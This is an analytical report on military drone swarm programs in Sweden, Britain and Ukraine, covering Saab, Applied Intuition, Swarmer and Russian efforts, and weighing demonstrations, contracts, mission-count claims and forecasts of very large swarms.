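The soldier directs the drones from a phone or tablet, and Saab says people can learn the system in days. Sweden plans to train conscripts on it. The simple controls make such quick training plausible, but it is hard to check the findings of dozens of drones on a phone screen, so the soldier would depend heavily on the software being right.

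Sweden announced that the swarm would be used for reconnaissance, surveillance and relaying data. Saab also mentioned missions "to combat threats", and Nordic Defence Sector reports that the drones could carry weapons. Saab does not appear to have publicly flown the swarm with weapons. No evidence connects the swarm with the Swedish drone that Amir reported had chosen and bombed its own target in 2026.

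#### What followed the announcement

The first test for the army was at Arctic Strike 25, an experimental exercise in Älvdalen in early 2025. Nordic Defence Sector called the swarm demonstration one of the exercise's most noted moments. It is unclear how many drones flew. The army was to introduce the system the same year if the tests succeeded. Tom's Hardware named the I 13 regiment in Falun as the first to receive it.

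A few searches found no order for the swarm or report of its delivery. This is only weak evidence that the program stalled, since Sweden had already kept it secret for a year. But there is no known public record of use to support the best-known number in European swarm control.

Sweden has continued to spend money on drones. In January, the Swedish Ministry of Defence announced that the government would invest more than 4 billion kronor in unmanned systems, including loitering munitions and reconnaissance drones (*More than SEK 5.3 billion to enhance drone and space capabilities*, 2026). In August, the country bought reconnaissance and combat drones that work together through shared software, according to Hill's *Sweden buys recce-strike vehicles, coupled by common software* (2026). Saab's program seems suited to this task, but that does not show that Sweden chose it.

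Saab's large Swedish orders from this period were for work other than swarm control. In April 2026 Sweden's procurement agency ordered about 2.6 billion kronor of counter-drone equipment from Saab, part of a package that Janes covered. Airforce Technology reports another order, worth about 2.9 billion kronor, for concept work on Sweden's future fighter system, which may include uncrewed aircraft.

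Even a successful test might not lead to a large drone order. The army chief, Jonny Lindfors, said that stockpiling 100,000 drones would make little sense because the technology becomes obsolete too quickly. An army that takes this view would buy drones in small batches and focus on software that can move from one model to the next.

### Connections to ships, fighters and artillery

The start-ups have built their best-known demonstrations around strikes. In an announcement reprinted by UAS Vision, Auterion described its Munich flight as "a unified, end-to-end kill chain", meaning every step from finding a target to hitting it. Airbus and Saab have demonstrated surveillance instead. Thales is in between, since it lists attack among its missions but used quadcopters in its first trials.

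Part of the reason is probably that these companies sell more than drones. The drone is the main product for a start-up like Stark, but Airbus can also use drones to make a customer's existing ships, helicopters or fighters more useful. In May 2026, Airbus and the Spanish Navy linked the patrol vessel Rayo, an H135 helicopter and two drones off Rota, using a separate Airbus system called HTeaming (Airbus, 2026). At their combat station, the ship's crew could see drone images from far beyond the range of the ship's own sensors. Two drones are enough to demonstrate such a connection, which may help explain why Airbus has not tried to impress buyers with large numbers of drones.

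Thales also says it connects land, air and naval systems. In Sweden, the theme of Arctic Strike 25 was "any sensor to any shooter". At the previous year's exercise, Swedish artillery took part in experiments that used air and ground robots to find targets. An unarmed reconnaissance swarm could therefore add to the army's striking power.

Start-ups need such connections too, but often have to fit their products into systems that someone else controls. Auterion sends its video to the ATAK map program, and Stark's Minerva worked with the Bundeswehr's software at Ohrdruf. A manufacturer that already supplies the aircraft or the combat station has an advantage because it knows the interfaces and may be able to change them.

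The disadvantage is that the software may not be usable until the aircraft is ready. Robert van Tilborg of Airbus says separating software from hardware allows upgrades in months, weeks or even days. But the first Airbus drone meant to accompany the Eurofighter is due in 2029, two years after the German brigade in Lithuania is supposed to have a working reconnaissance and strike system with munitions from Stark and Helsing.

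Saab built its swarm software in a year, so a company's age alone does not explain the difference in speed. Still, the start-ups are ahead in known orders. Germany is buying loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing and paying for Auterion's joint-venture drones for Ukraine, while a limited search found no public orders for swarm software from Thales, Airbus or Saab. But the drones Germany ordered can each attack alone, and their makers have not yet shown publicly that these models can fight as a swarm.

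## Swarm trials in Britain

Britain has signed a public contract for swarm software, but so far only for a test bed. *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development* (Macey, 2026) reported in February that Applied Intuition UK, the British subsidiary of an American software company, had won the first phase of a project called Software Defined Swarms. The customer is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

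### Eight drones near Usk

About ten weeks later, on 28 April, the company showed its work to the ministry and journalists near Usk in southeast Wales. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) lists the other members of the consortium. Evolve Dynamics makes the Wolfe-NATO quadcopters that flew, Rowden Technologies provides digital infrastructure, and SAIF Autonomy works on the AI. Lancaster University and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash are also members.

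The Telegraph almost certainly reported on the same trial a few days later, describing a swarm built in four months. RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Telegraph article also names Applied Intuition, Wales and eight quadcopters, and Janes mentions that other media attended. The only mismatch is the development time, because the contract was less than four months old. The companies probably began work before the award. They may also have adapted existing software, since Guy Hennings Haahr, who leads Applied Intuition UK's work on land systems, told Janes that autonomy software takes "extensive development effort".

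Two of the quadcopters flew ahead to scan the ground, and the other six tracked targets that stood in for an armored column. A human operator then gave the swarm permission to attack, and it carried out a simulated bombing. As in Auterion's Maryland demonstration, one decision apparently covered the whole attack. Unlike in Maryland, where the operator found the tank, the software found the targets in Wales.

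Much of the scenario was imaginary. It included larger fixed-wing drones, which can operate up to about 80 kilometers away, but they did not fly because the organizers had shortened the distances. Any information they supposedly sent to the quadcopters must have come from a script or a simulation. The control room, in a shipping container, was 80 kilometers behind the front line only in the scenario, so the event did not test a radio link of that length.

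Each quadcopter also had its own pilot standing by, which Hennings Haahr described as a safety requirement for the day. That is reasonable for an experimental system, and it doesn't mean that the pilots flew the drones. But the project aims to end the need for one controller per drone, so the best measure of progress would be how often a pilot had to take over. Neither account of the Welsh trial gives that figure, though developers of self-driving cars have long published similar ones for their safety drivers.

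Hennings Haahr said there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. This may be true of the software if each drone reacts only to its neighbors, but the operator's attention is still limited. An earlier Dstl trial had one operator and three uncrewed vehicles, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations*. Using eight drones is an advance on that trial if one person could have managed all eight without the pilots.

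Applied Intuition had made more than 200 test flights by May. If each drone's takeoff counts as a flight, that is about 25 flights of the full swarm. The company does most of its testing in simulation, where it can run thousands of attempts faster than real time and fix basic faults before paying for time on a range.

RBC-Ukraine reported that the company was waiting for the ministry to decide on further funding. The first phase had ended in April, and the test bed now supports other experiments, according to a parliamentary answer by the armed forces minister, Al Carns, cited in Defense Magazine's *Swarming the Battlefield*.

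### Three armies on Salisbury Plain

The Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 tested whether different countries' swarms could share what they found. British, American and Australian troops took part as members of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. The experiment took place near Copehill Down, on Salisbury Plain in England, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) and UK Defence Journal's *Allies test drone swarm warfare at UK experiment* (2026). Glenton (2026), in *UK military trial drone swarm technology with European allies*, mistakenly places it in Germany.

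The experiment lasted three weeks. The first two were for planning and preparation, and in the third, the three countries took turns flying missions. The British Army considers the data-sharing system the biggest achievement. A British swarm sends its information to a British server, which immediately passes it to an American and an Australian server.

The connection therefore runs between servers, not directly between drones. If a British drone's battery ran low, a nearby American drone could take over its search area only if the request passed through two servers. Since the countries took turns, they probably did not fly a mixed swarm. Sharing through servers is still useful for reconnaissance, because a few seconds' delay hardly matters when the target is a parked rocket launcher. But if jamming cuts a swarm off from its server, the swarm also loses its connection to the allies.

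Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The drones searched woodland for possible targets in almost continuous rain.

Soldiers also trained the target recognition software. According to the British Army, such software must be trained on thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects and distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called the work "a mammoth task" and said the soldiers had put in "a significant number" of images, without giving a figure. During the missions, soldiers confirmed or corrected the software's identifications, and engineers retrained the models in the field. The three countries could exchange models.

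This method is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed targets. If the software mistakes a log pile for a tank, a soldier sees the picture and corrects the error. But if it overlooks a tank under the trees, it flags nothing, and the error goes uncorrected unless someone reviews the rest of the footage. The organizers of an exercise can check for missed targets because they know where the vehicles are, but soldiers in combat don't have that information.

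Repeated training on Salisbury Plain can also make the software look better than it is, because the models may learn the particular vehicles and woods there. A fair test would use vehicles and terrain that were not in the training data. The Australian account says the models got better at spotting targets but does not mention such a test.

The last missions were "assessed", so the armies presumably have scores, but the public accounts do not include any. They omit the number of targets found or missed, the false-alarm rate, the operators' workload and how long data took to pass from one country's swarm to another's. They also do not mention any jamming during the flights, although the British Army gives jamming as a reason for wanting AI-powered swarms.

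The three countries also worked on common rules for what a swarm is allowed to do. Much like orders to a soldier, these would be set before the swarm acts. The British Army has not published the rules or said whether the three countries agreed on them. It plans a much bigger experiment for 2027 that will add virtual drones to real ones to match the size of a swarm in combat.

### Ukraine's battlefield images

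Ukraine already has far more labeled images than soldiers could produce in a three-week exercise. Its Defense Ministry runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform where approved companies train AI models on data from the war. The platform holds more than 5 million labeled frames, mainly from Ukraine's battle management system, DELTA, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). At ten seconds a frame, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to label them.

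Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026) gives another figure, more than six million object detections. A frame that shows three tanks can contain three detections. The two totals may not cover the same material, because Livingstone describes the detections as sensor data in addition to the frames.

Kyiv announced in March that it would let allies train drone software on its battlefield data, and Britain signed an AI partnership with Ukraine on 24 August. On 25 September, the British Ministry of Defence opened a competition for up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data platform, but did not yet give them access. Großwald reported that the ministry would choose the firms within weeks and that proposals had to serve both countries.

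The companies work with the data inside a secure system and cannot download it. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The firms are presumably allowed to take their trained models out, since drones could not use them otherwise. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, and three products tested on it are in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* (2026).

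#### Why real images matter

Recognition software is trained on labeled pictures, with adjustments that make its labeling errors less likely, so it learns whatever distinguishes those particular pictures. If most of them show clean tanks on a parade ground, it may do badly with a muddy tank under a camouflage net, half hidden by a wall and filmed from above by a shaking camera with a weak signal. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) calls battlefield datasets crucial for teaching models to recognize how people and machines look and behave there.

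Pictures of harmless objects matter as much as pictures of tanks in training the recognition software. A swarm might film 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks. If the software recognizes 9 of the tanks but also mistakes 5 percent of the other 990 vehicles for tanks, the operator gets about 59 alerts, and 50 of them are false. If better training cuts that error rate to 1 percent, only about 10 alerts are false, and almost half of all alerts are real.

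Public descriptions of the Avengers data list tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. They include no count of labeled tractors or delivery vans, though many must appear in the background of the 5 million frames.

The data will solve only part of the problem for the British army. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a model may identify a T-72 but not which side it belongs to. The British army would also have to add pictures of its own and its allies' vehicles. And because the data is released after a delay, models may be slow to recognize vehicles with new kinds of camouflage.

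Official statements present the agreement as a step toward swarms. According to dpa-AFX's *British Companies To Access Key Ukraine Data To Develop AI Drone Swarms* (2026), the data will serve "advanced drone swarms". Labeled images can teach a drone to recognize a howitzer without teaching a group of drones to coordinate. They could help a swarm indirectly, because a drone that recognizes objects on board has less to send by radio. The ministry particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

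Other uses may come first. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defense source who mentioned "decision support and target identification" in August. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the initiative's first technology should go to a British defense site, to protect bases from protesters and people trying to gather intelligence.

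### What the Defence Investment Plan promises

The British government published its military spending plan on 30 June 2026, after a long delay, according to Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026). In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence promises more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, but it links much smaller amounts to swarms.

The main promise is to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". This is one of four priorities of Taskforce RAID, a new unit that is meant to put AI into military use quickly and has £100 million over the four years. The plan does not divide the money among the priorities, but an equal split would give swarms £25 million, or about £6 million a year. For comparison, the plan sets aside £220 million for Project NYX, which is to deliver up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters. That is roughly £9 million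 per drone, including development, so £25 million would pay for fewer than three.

A further £50 million will go to payloads that aircraft can launch in flight, "such as swarms of small drones". Swarms are only an example, so the money could go to other payloads.

Larger budgets could help indirectly. The army, the commandos and the special forces will get £400 million for cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons, which could include drones that later receive swarm software. The new Uncrewed Systems Centre will get £310 million and is responsible for common standards and open architectures. If it sets a standard for messages between drones, it could reduce the risk of vendor lock-in that Terhorst describes.

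In June 2025, John Healey, then defense secretary, announced more than £100 million in initial funding for land drone swarms, Janes reported. Janes linked this sum to the drones that will accompany Apache helicopters, so the money was probably for what the plan now lists as Project NYX. It is separate from the £100 million for Taskforce RAID. Two dozen large drones that escort helicopters might coordinate among themselves, but they are very different from a swarm of cheap quadcopters.

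The plan sets no target for swarm size and no date for a swarm to enter service. Lee also points out in *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation* that it gives no total for the drones Britain will buy. The taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months, and it can start new projects as well as speed up existing ones. Software Defined Swarms would be an obvious candidate, though the passage on the taskforce does not name it. The ministry must report to Parliament on the plan's progress every year, starting by July 2027, which should show whether the sprints produced anything soldiers can use.

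Tollast, in the RUSI commentary, estimates that the British army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force. The army could quickly get more out of them by letting each direct several drones. Tollast thinks the plan sends industry a good signal, but warns that it will achieve little if Britain remains reluctant to buy drones for fear that they will soon be obsolete. Software updates make that fear less justified, and soldiers cannot learn to use swarms without drones to practice on.

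### Why BAE thinks swarms are a long way off

On 26 May, a month after the demonstration near Usk, BAE Systems published its assessment that swarms are far from real deployment. Bashar Ahmad, an executive scientist at the company, argues that the obstacle is control, not the drones themselves, because every additional drone brings more screens, inputs and decisions. Operators also have to trust a swarm to do what they intend and "not overstep".

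BAE Systems offers its own AI Drone Controller. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, by voice or in writing, and the drones work out how to achieve it. Each drone makes decisions locally, and if one is lost, the others reorganize. BAE says it is demonstrating coordinated behavior with several air and ground systems but does not say how many.

The OFFSET exercise suggests that operators can manage a swarm when communications are good and targets are easy to identify. In combat, meeting those conditions may be harder than providing a simple control screen. BAE accepts that a swarm has to cope with poor communications and lost drones, but offers no test results for either.

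However, orders in ordinary language can be ambiguous. "Watch the road north of the village" is quick to say, but there may be two roads. Tapping one on a map makes the choice clear. With a spoken order, the software has to show which road it selected and the operator has to check, which uses some of the time saved.

Tollast is more optimistic than BAE, but is not considering only self-organizing groups. Tollast argues that waiting for full autonomy means missing what is already possible, such as one operator launching a salvo of drones that can change course or return when they encounter jamming. Ukrainian forces already use swarm software on a small scale, so BAE's "long way" describes large, self-organizing swarms better than small, closely supervised groups.

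Trust in a swarm may take longer to establish than control of it, because trust requires many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a swarm oversteps its orders in fewer than 1 in 100 missions, an army would need about 300 missions in a row without a violation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Applied Intuition's 200 test flights would not be enough even if each had been a full mission and none had gone wrong. Simulation can add thousands of missions, but it tests only situations its programmers thought of.

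## Swarm software in combat in Ukraine

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, makes software that flies groups of drones. Alex Fink, its US chief executive, and Westlake say the software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, compared with Applied Intuition's 200 test flights. Tollast judged in the RUSI commentary that nobody had used swarms there on any meaningful scale. Both claims can be true if most of the missions did not involve drones that coordinated with one another, and the available figures suggest that they did not.

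### One scout and two bombers

The most detailed public account of a Swarmer attack comes from The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025), published on 2 September 2025. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times described a common operation against a Russian trench. It involves one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs. The steps below combine the Journal's account with details from DeepLearning.AI's *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same report:

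1. The operator gives the drones a zone to search.
2. The reconnaissance drone films the zone, and the operator sees targets marked in the video.
3. The operator orders the attack.
4. The bombers follow a route that the reconnaissance drone has mapped.
5. The drones settle among themselves which bomber releases its bombs first, and when.
6. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognizes that the target is destroyed.

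In the fifth step, the software takes into account each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery power and remaining bombs. Each bomber can carry up to 25. The public accounts do not explain how the software weighs these factors, for example when the closer bomber has only two bombs left. If the sixth step works reliably, Swarmer's drones can do something the HX-2 near Pokrovsk could not.

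This attack meets the strict definition of a swarm because the drones exchange information and divide the work. It is also about as small as a swarm can be, since experts cited by The Cipher Brief set the minimum at three drones.

The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. Fewer transmissions give the enemy less to jam, but an order to abort may have to wait up to a minute, during which a bomber flying at an assumed 40 kilometers an hour covers almost 700 meters. The drones cannot dodge when shot at. They can adapt when one of them drops out, but they can't change their plan to avoid air defenses, as in Pettyjohn's scenario.

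Accounts differ on how much the operator decides. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, wrote of coordinated attacks "without direct operator control". The Journal wrote that the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean a command given after the drone finds a trench or a standing command given before. The sequence of steps above follows *Drone Swarms Go to War*, in which the operator sees the target first. It also fits the view of Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, who told Mind.ua in *Lords of the Swarm* that a person should be responsible for the key decisions.

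#### Three people for three drones

The crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator. Cherevko reports that the same mission would otherwise take nine people, so the software cuts the crew by two-thirds. The mission still needs three people for three drones, and the term "one operator" refers only to the person who gives the orders.

Larger groups of drones would save more labor. If the same crew could handle eight drones, the most the officer had heard of in combat, there would be almost three drones per person. Public accounts do not include the crew sizes for those larger missions.

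### From 3 drones to 690

Several very different numbers circulate for Swarmer's software:

| Drones | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| 3 | The officer's usual combat mission in 2025 |
| 8 | The largest reported combat mission |
| 25 | The largest reported test |
| 100 | A test that Swarmer was preparing in 2025 |
| 690 | The design limit |

The first two numbers are the most informative because they come from a user describing combat. Even the larger one is less than half of the 18 drones in the Vesti summary. The design limit of 690 drones is the least informative. *Drone Swarms Go to War* does not explain where it comes from, and a program can accept that many drones in its settings long before anyone can connect them by radio. Linking every pair would take almost 238,000 links. Swarmer presumably avoids that, but Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against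 Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the networks with much smaller groups.

At a demonstration near Kyiv in late April 2024, five engineers needed about 20 minutes to prepare the drones, according to OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024). That group also had two bombers, and the operator approved the attack. Swarmer deliberately limited the first combat version of its software to one type of drone. Oleksandr Arapov, the company's product chief, told Mind.ua that F-16 pilots take ten years to learn to fly in a group. The comparison is inexact because the drones do not have to dogfight, but it illustrates why getting 100 drones to cooperate is harder than launching them.

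Publicly reported group sizes did not rise in 2026. In March, *Stronger together* still gave 25 drones as the largest test. In August, Artem Veselov repeated the figures three, eight and 25 in *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian military site Militarnyi. Veselov called coordination on this scale technologically significant but still tactical, and far from coordinating hundreds of drones across a large battlefield. Swarmer does not appear to have announced a result for the 100-drone test. Secrecy could explain this, but Swarmer listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2026, which would give it good reason to publicize a success.

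The number of drones with Swarmer's software is growing much faster than the size of the groups they fly in. In May, the company announced a contract for more than 16,000 licenses, for SkyKnight bombers and other drones. MT Newswires' *Swarmer Unit Wins $2.9 Million Drone Software Contract* (2026) values the contract at $2.9 million, or about $180 per license. The buyer, Meta Bureau, can upgrade some of the licenses for another $10.4 million. The announcement refers to autonomous flight technology, which is also useful to a bomber flying alone, so the licensed drones will not necessarily all fly in swarms.

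By the end of June, the value of the SkyKnight contracts had risen to $3.9 million. But Swarmer recorded only about $200,000 of that as revenue in the second quarter, when it lost $7.3 million, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million*. Large-scale paid use was therefore only beginning in mid-2026, two years after the company's first combat missions.

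### Drones that wait for a target

Sine Engineering's Pasika leaves more of the attack to the operator. Its FPV drones navigate to an area on their own, then wait there for the operator to assign targets.

An operator with the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, said in *Stronger together* that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. This explanation is plausible because an FPV drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour needs ten minutes to reach a target 10 kilometers away, but only one minute if it is already circling 1 kilometer from it. As with Virtus, waiting uses battery power. Samosud's account comes from a single user and includes no figures for hits or losses.

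Pasika gets several drones into position, but the operator can still slow the attack. Suppose six drones are waiting and a pilot needs 30 seconds to steer each one into its target. The sixth drone then waits two and a half minutes. If the operator instead needs only 5 seconds to mark each target, and the drones fly the final approach themselves, the sixth waits 25 seconds.

The Fourth Law is working to reduce how much help each drone needs, an aim it calls "massively scalable autonomy". *Stronger together* lists the company's next challenges as automating bombing, finding and identifying targets, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing, all of which crew members now do. Terminal guidance is not on the list, presumably because the company already offers it.

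Drones that could do all this would still need to coordinate to work as a swarm. If a thousand drones each chose a target without sharing that choice with the others, ten might dive at the same tank while nine other tanks drove on. The Fourth Law's approach could supply the large numbers of drones that the European trials lack, but it would need something like Swarmer's coordination to use them well.

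### What counts as a mission

Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software "supported" more than 100,000 missions. They do not define the word or say how many drones flew in each. At least three kinds of mission could qualify:

| Mission | Coordination among the drones |
|---|---|
| One drone flies alone with Swarmer's software | None |
| Several drones fly to an area on their own, and pilots then take over | Little, perhaps only to avoid collisions |
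| A scout and two bombers divide up an attack | Yes |

In May, Fink described the second kind to the news agency AFP, calling it "early swarm technology". Swarmer's systems can send several drones to an area autonomously before human pilots step in, according to AFP's report in Malay Mail (2026). In Tollast's terms, this is closer to one operator with many drones, or even to several pilots whose drones share an autopilot for the journey.

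Attacks of the third kind appear to be a small minority of the 100,000 missions Swarmer cites. The officer in the Journal's report had used the software a little more than a hundred times in about a year. At that rate, it would take around 550 units to fly 100,000 missions between April 2024 and February 2026, when Swarmer was already citing that total. Hundreds of units flying coordinated attacks would be hard to reconcile with the small-scale use the Journal described, and Russian soldiers would probably have noticed.

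The total also changed oddly. Around the time of the Journal's report, Straight Arrow News put it at more than 10,000 missions. If that was up to date, Swarmer added about 90,000 in five months, or some 600 a day. The older figure may have been out of date, Swarmer may have begun to count more kinds of mission, or many more single drones may have received the software. In its results of 10 November 2026, Swarmer (2026) still wrote "more than 100,000", although at its average pace up to February it would have added about 40,000 by then. Swarmer is probably repeating a round number from its stock market launch rather than keeping a public tally.

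Swarmer counts missions from April 2024, the month of the demonstration near Kyiv. But according to the Journal, Ukrainian forces first used the coordinated system, to lay mines, about a year before its report, so around September 2024. The missions in between may have used simpler parts of the software, which would fit a broad definition of the missions Swarmer counts.

The claim may still be true. A company listed in the United States takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its products. But Swarmer claims very little by saying "supported", and Fink and Westlake, who write that "we develop these systems", have an interest in NATO buying more of them. They open by writing that Ukraine "already uses" swarm systems, but later write, more cautiously, that Ukraine is "already developing this model in combat".

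#### Other judgments

Tollast does not deny that small groups of drones have coordinated in combat. The RUSI commentary says Ukraine has seen drones act as a system "to an extent", and quotes a Ukrainian specialist who calls the combat swarm "the holy grail". Veselov agrees that neither side has achieved swarming in combat at scale.

Ukrainian officials have also been cautious. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said a dozen companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of that year. Fifteen months later, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, told AFP in an interview carried by Malay Mail that swarms were "currently in the testing phase" and that there was a lot the center could not say. Tests in Ukraine can include attacks on real trenches, so a swarm in testing may also be in combat.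 This probably explains why some defense outlets reported tests or isolated cases while others reported "regular use", a difference Ukraine's Arms Monitor noted after the Journal's report.

*Stronger together* credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups firing rockets. It is unclear how those drones communicated. Analysts told the Journal that Ukraine's routine use of swarms was new.

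The best candidate for a large swarm attack dates from March 2026. Russian military commentators described "massive" Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which hit targets up to 20 kilometers deep and allowed Ukrainian troops to advance quickly. *Stronger together* suggests that swarms may have played a role. But hundreds of crews, each flying one drone on a common schedule, could have looked the same from the ground, and the commentators could not see whether the drones were exchanging messages.

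#### Cargo first

The clearest official evidence of one person directing many drones at the front concerns deliveries. *Multi-drone control*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on 6 November 2026, describes a system that the 108th Separate Assault Battalion (the Da Vinci Wolves) uses to send supplies to its positions. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes.

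Because the drones take off at staggered times, one operator can fly the end of each delivery by hand. If that takes three minutes per drone, ten drones need half an hour of piloting and must arrive at least three minutes apart. An attack meant to overwhelm a defense needs the drones to arrive together, which would require more than one pilot.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month. It does not give the numbers, and better weather or more drones could account for part of the increase. The ministry also exaggerates in calling the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. Flying without GPS protects them from satellite jamming, but the operator still needs a radio link for the final minutes.

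Cargo is a sensible place to start because dropping a crate of water in the wrong field wastes a trip, while dropping a bomb there may kill a farmer. The ministry does not describe a swarm in the strict sense, since the drones follow routes calculated by the software and do not appear to reassign deliveries among themselves.

Brave1, the government body that supports Ukrainian defense start-ups, says several companies are also working on swarm functions for interceptor drones that cost about $1,200 each. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade* reports that Brave1 considers systems that let one person control several interceptors closer to large-scale use than interceptors that communicate with one another.

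### Why Operation Spiderweb was only swarm-like

Tollast calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's covert attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, "swarm-like". The label is understandable because Ukraine used 117 small drones at once, software flew them part of the way, and they did damage far out of proportion to their cost. Scientific American reports that Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while more conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

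The Spiderweb drones combined autopilot software, much of it open-source, with machine vision that could recognize a target. Each drone in a swarm needs both. There was no sign, however, that the drones exchanged information or divided the target aircraft among themselves. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organization CNA, told The Cipher Brief that members of a swarm must share information with one another, including their own condition, their progress toward the target and any changes on the ground. According to the article, Spiderweb still relied heavily on human direction.

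Human planners coordinated the drones. Veselov writes that they spent 18 months choosing targets, smuggling the drones deep into Russia and timing the attack. Planning was enough because the targets were parked bombers, which can be assigned to particular drones in advance. It would not work against a tank company that moves every hour. Even in this attack, a real swarm would have helped if, for example, the first drone at an airfield had found half the bombers gone, because the others could then have switched to the remaining bombers without waiting for their pilots.

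Veselov adds that one exceptional strike does not give an army a lasting capability unless the army can repeat it after the enemy has understood how it worked. Much of the appeal of software that coordinates drones is that it is easier to reuse than a smuggling operation.

### Russian work

Russia has increased the size of its drone raids before developing coordination between the drones. Veselov finds no public evidence that the Shaheds in its large raids negotiate targets or reorganize an attack in flight. Some of the decoys that fly with them may relay communications, which matters because a swarm first needs a network that carries messages between drones. Tollast points to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, which he attributes to a lack of software for planning and directing them.

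The V2U is the closest known Russian equivalent to Swarmer's small drone groups. Other Russian projects are less advanced as swarms than they sound. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, described the RD-8, a Russian carrier drone that transports two FPV drones and communicates at ranges of up to 150 kilometers. The RD-8 extends the FPV drones' reach but does not make them cooperate.

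The Russian state-owned company Rostec has announced a more ambitious system in which one operator would control up to ten Supercam attack drones. Software would divide the targets, set the order of attack and send one drone to check the results, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia develops coordinated drone swarm system based on Supercam UAVs*. Rostec described the system as a concept, and nobody has independently confirmed that it works. Bendett told The Cipher Brief that Russia and Ukraine were both "really busy" developing swarms, and that China was helping Russia obtain microelectronics. Bendett thought both sides already had the necessary components, but that nobody had yet put them together.

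## Larger swarms and the defenses against them

The largest reported combat group using Swarmer's software had eight drones. The Vesti summary mentions the idea of a group of more than 8,000 drones and a German official's warning that air defenses would hardly cope.

### The 10,000-drone forecast

Marcel Yon heads Autonomous Teaming, a German company that develops both swarm technology and systems for stopping drones. According to Vesti, Yon said the next stage could be formations of thousands of drones acting at once on land, in the air and at sea. He added that 10,000 fully autonomous drones acting together would be a completely new kind of combat capability.

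This is a weak forecast because Yon gave no date and began with "if". Vesti's quotation also has an ellipsis in the middle, where a qualification may have been cut. Yon's company can also gain from the idea, since governments that are impressed or frightened by huge swarms may want to buy one or buy protection against them.

Jens Römer, whom Vesti calls the technical director of Zitis, gave the warning about air defense. Zitis develops technical tools, such as software for digital forensics and surveillance, for Germany's police and domestic intelligence service. It does not operate air defenses, so Römer speaks as an informed outsider. It is unclear what size of attack he had in mind, because Vesti puts the warning directly after the figure of 10,000 but The Times may have placed it elsewhere.

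The biggest change with a swarm of 10,000 drones would be who decides on strikes. One operator taking 20 seconds per approval would need almost 56 hours to authorize 10,000 strikes, so people could only set general limits in advance.

Coordination, on the other hand, might matter less in a large swarm than in a small one. Suppose 18 drones each pick one of 18 targets at random, without coordinating. On average, about six targets get no drone, because others get two or three. If 10,000 drones pick at random among 1,000 targets, each target gets about ten, and very probably none is left out. An army with that many drones could make up for poor coordination by wasting most of them. It might have to, because linking every pair would take about 50 million radio links.

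### What has flown so far

Apart from pre-programmed light shows, the largest public examples are far below 10,000:

| Program | Drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perdix, United States, 2016 | 103 | Flown |
| Chinese fixed-wing test, by 2020 | 119 | Flown |
| Raytheon, Fort Campbell, 2021 | 130, plus 30 simulated | Operated, including ground vehicles |
| Northrop Grumman, Fort Campbell, 2021 | 174 | Operated, though perhaps not all were physical |
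| DARPA's container swarm, 2026 | Up to 500 | Requested |
| Pentagon prize for command software, 2026 | No number announced | Contest |
| China's Atlas system | Unclear | Reportedly demonstrated |
| Yon's swarm | 10,000 | Idea |

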